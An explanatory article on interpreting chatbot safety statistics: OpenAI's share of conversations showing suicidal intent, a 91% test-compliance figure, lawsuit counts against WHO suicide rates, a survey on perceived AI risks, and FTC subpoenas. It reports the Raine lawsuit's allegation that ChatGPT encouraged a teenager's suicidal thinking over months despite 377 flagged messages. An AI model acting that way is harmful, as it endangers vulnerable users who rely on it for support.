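The arithmetic in those headlines is correct, and a government can use the headcount to see how many people might need help, which the percentage alone doesn't show. But the headcount grows with the number of users. If ChatGPT's audience doubled and the share stayed at 0.15%, the headline would be 2.4 million, and many readers would think the problem had become twice as bad for the average user. OpenAI gave a third figure, 0.05% of messages, which makes the same problem look smaller still.

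None of the three is a failure rate, because a person in distress may get a good answer. OpenAI also published a test with more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which its newest model behaved as intended 91% of the time. OpenAI chose these conversations for being difficult, so the other 9% is a poor basis for estimating how many people in danger ChatGPT fails every week. Applied to 1.2 million people, it gives 108,000, which could be far too high. The rate could also be too low for people who talk to the chatbot for months, if long conversations go wrong more often than the ones in the test.

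The lawsuits against OpenAI each concern one person. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking over months of conversation. Other families and users filed seven more suits that November, four of them over suicides. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Adam's death.

The number of lawsuits is almost useless for estimating a rate. According to the World Health Organization, more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, about 9 in every 100,000. If ChatGPT's 800 million users died by suicide at that rate, about 1,400 would die each week even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone, and some of those deaths would follow conversations with it. But very few families see the conversations, let alone sue, so a handful of lawsuits isn't evidence that harm is rare either.

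The details of a case are much better evidence than the number of cases. The Raines' complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm content and that the company didn't step in. If a court finds this is true, it will have found a fault in how the product handles warnings, and that fault could affect other users in the same way. A person could read the transcripts, accept the 0.15% figure as accurate, and still conclude that the product was unsafe for a teenager in Adam's condition.

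### Which failures people know about

People who can't look up a failure rate have to estimate one from their own use and what they have heard. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. They wrote 24 scenarios in which Waso fails, based on incidents in the news, and asked participants what kinds of failure they knew of and how likely they thought those failures were.

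Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as made-up facts, but often didn't know about failures that begin earlier, when a company collects data or designs the product. This roughly fits the availability heuristic, since people can easily recall a ridiculous answer but seldom see how a company gathers its data. It isn't clear evidence that the news is responsible, because people who use a chatbot often will have caught it making something up themselves.

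Even if people who follow AI news judged failures more likely, that alone wouldn't show that the news had changed their minds. People who already worry about AI may read more about it, and people who read more may know more. Li and colleagues mention an earlier study of ChatGPT in which people who knew more about it saw greater risks, while people who had used it tended to see its benefits. They also cite a survey by Tolsdorf and colleagues, whose participants rated most chatbot risks as unlikely, except unhelpful answers and misinformation. This suggests that a few vivid stories aren't enough to make every kind of failure seem common.

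Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by showing an incident story to only some participants. But for most chatbots, nobody outside the company could check participants' estimates of the failure rate against the true rate.

### What the Federal Trade Commission asked for

Regulators can demand numbers that journalists and researchers can't get. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

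Those requests cover single incidents and the processes meant to prevent them. Documents on safeguards may well contain failure rates, but the requests do not include a question about how many failures occurred in how many uses. The FTC came closer to asking that a year earlier, in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies that offer companion chatbots, including OpenAI, to explain how they measure, test and monitor harmful effects before and after release.

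The FTC has good reasons to start with incidents and processes. A company that ignored its own warnings may have treated its customers unfairly even if few of them got hurt, and the FTC can prove that from internal documents without knowing the number of uses. But incidents alone can't show whether a claim about frequency is true. If a company had told customers that serious failures were "extremely rare", neither one failure nor 50 a week out of 50 million conversations would make the claim deceptive. To check the claim, the FTC would need the number of failures, the number of uses and the company's definition of a failure, all for the same period.
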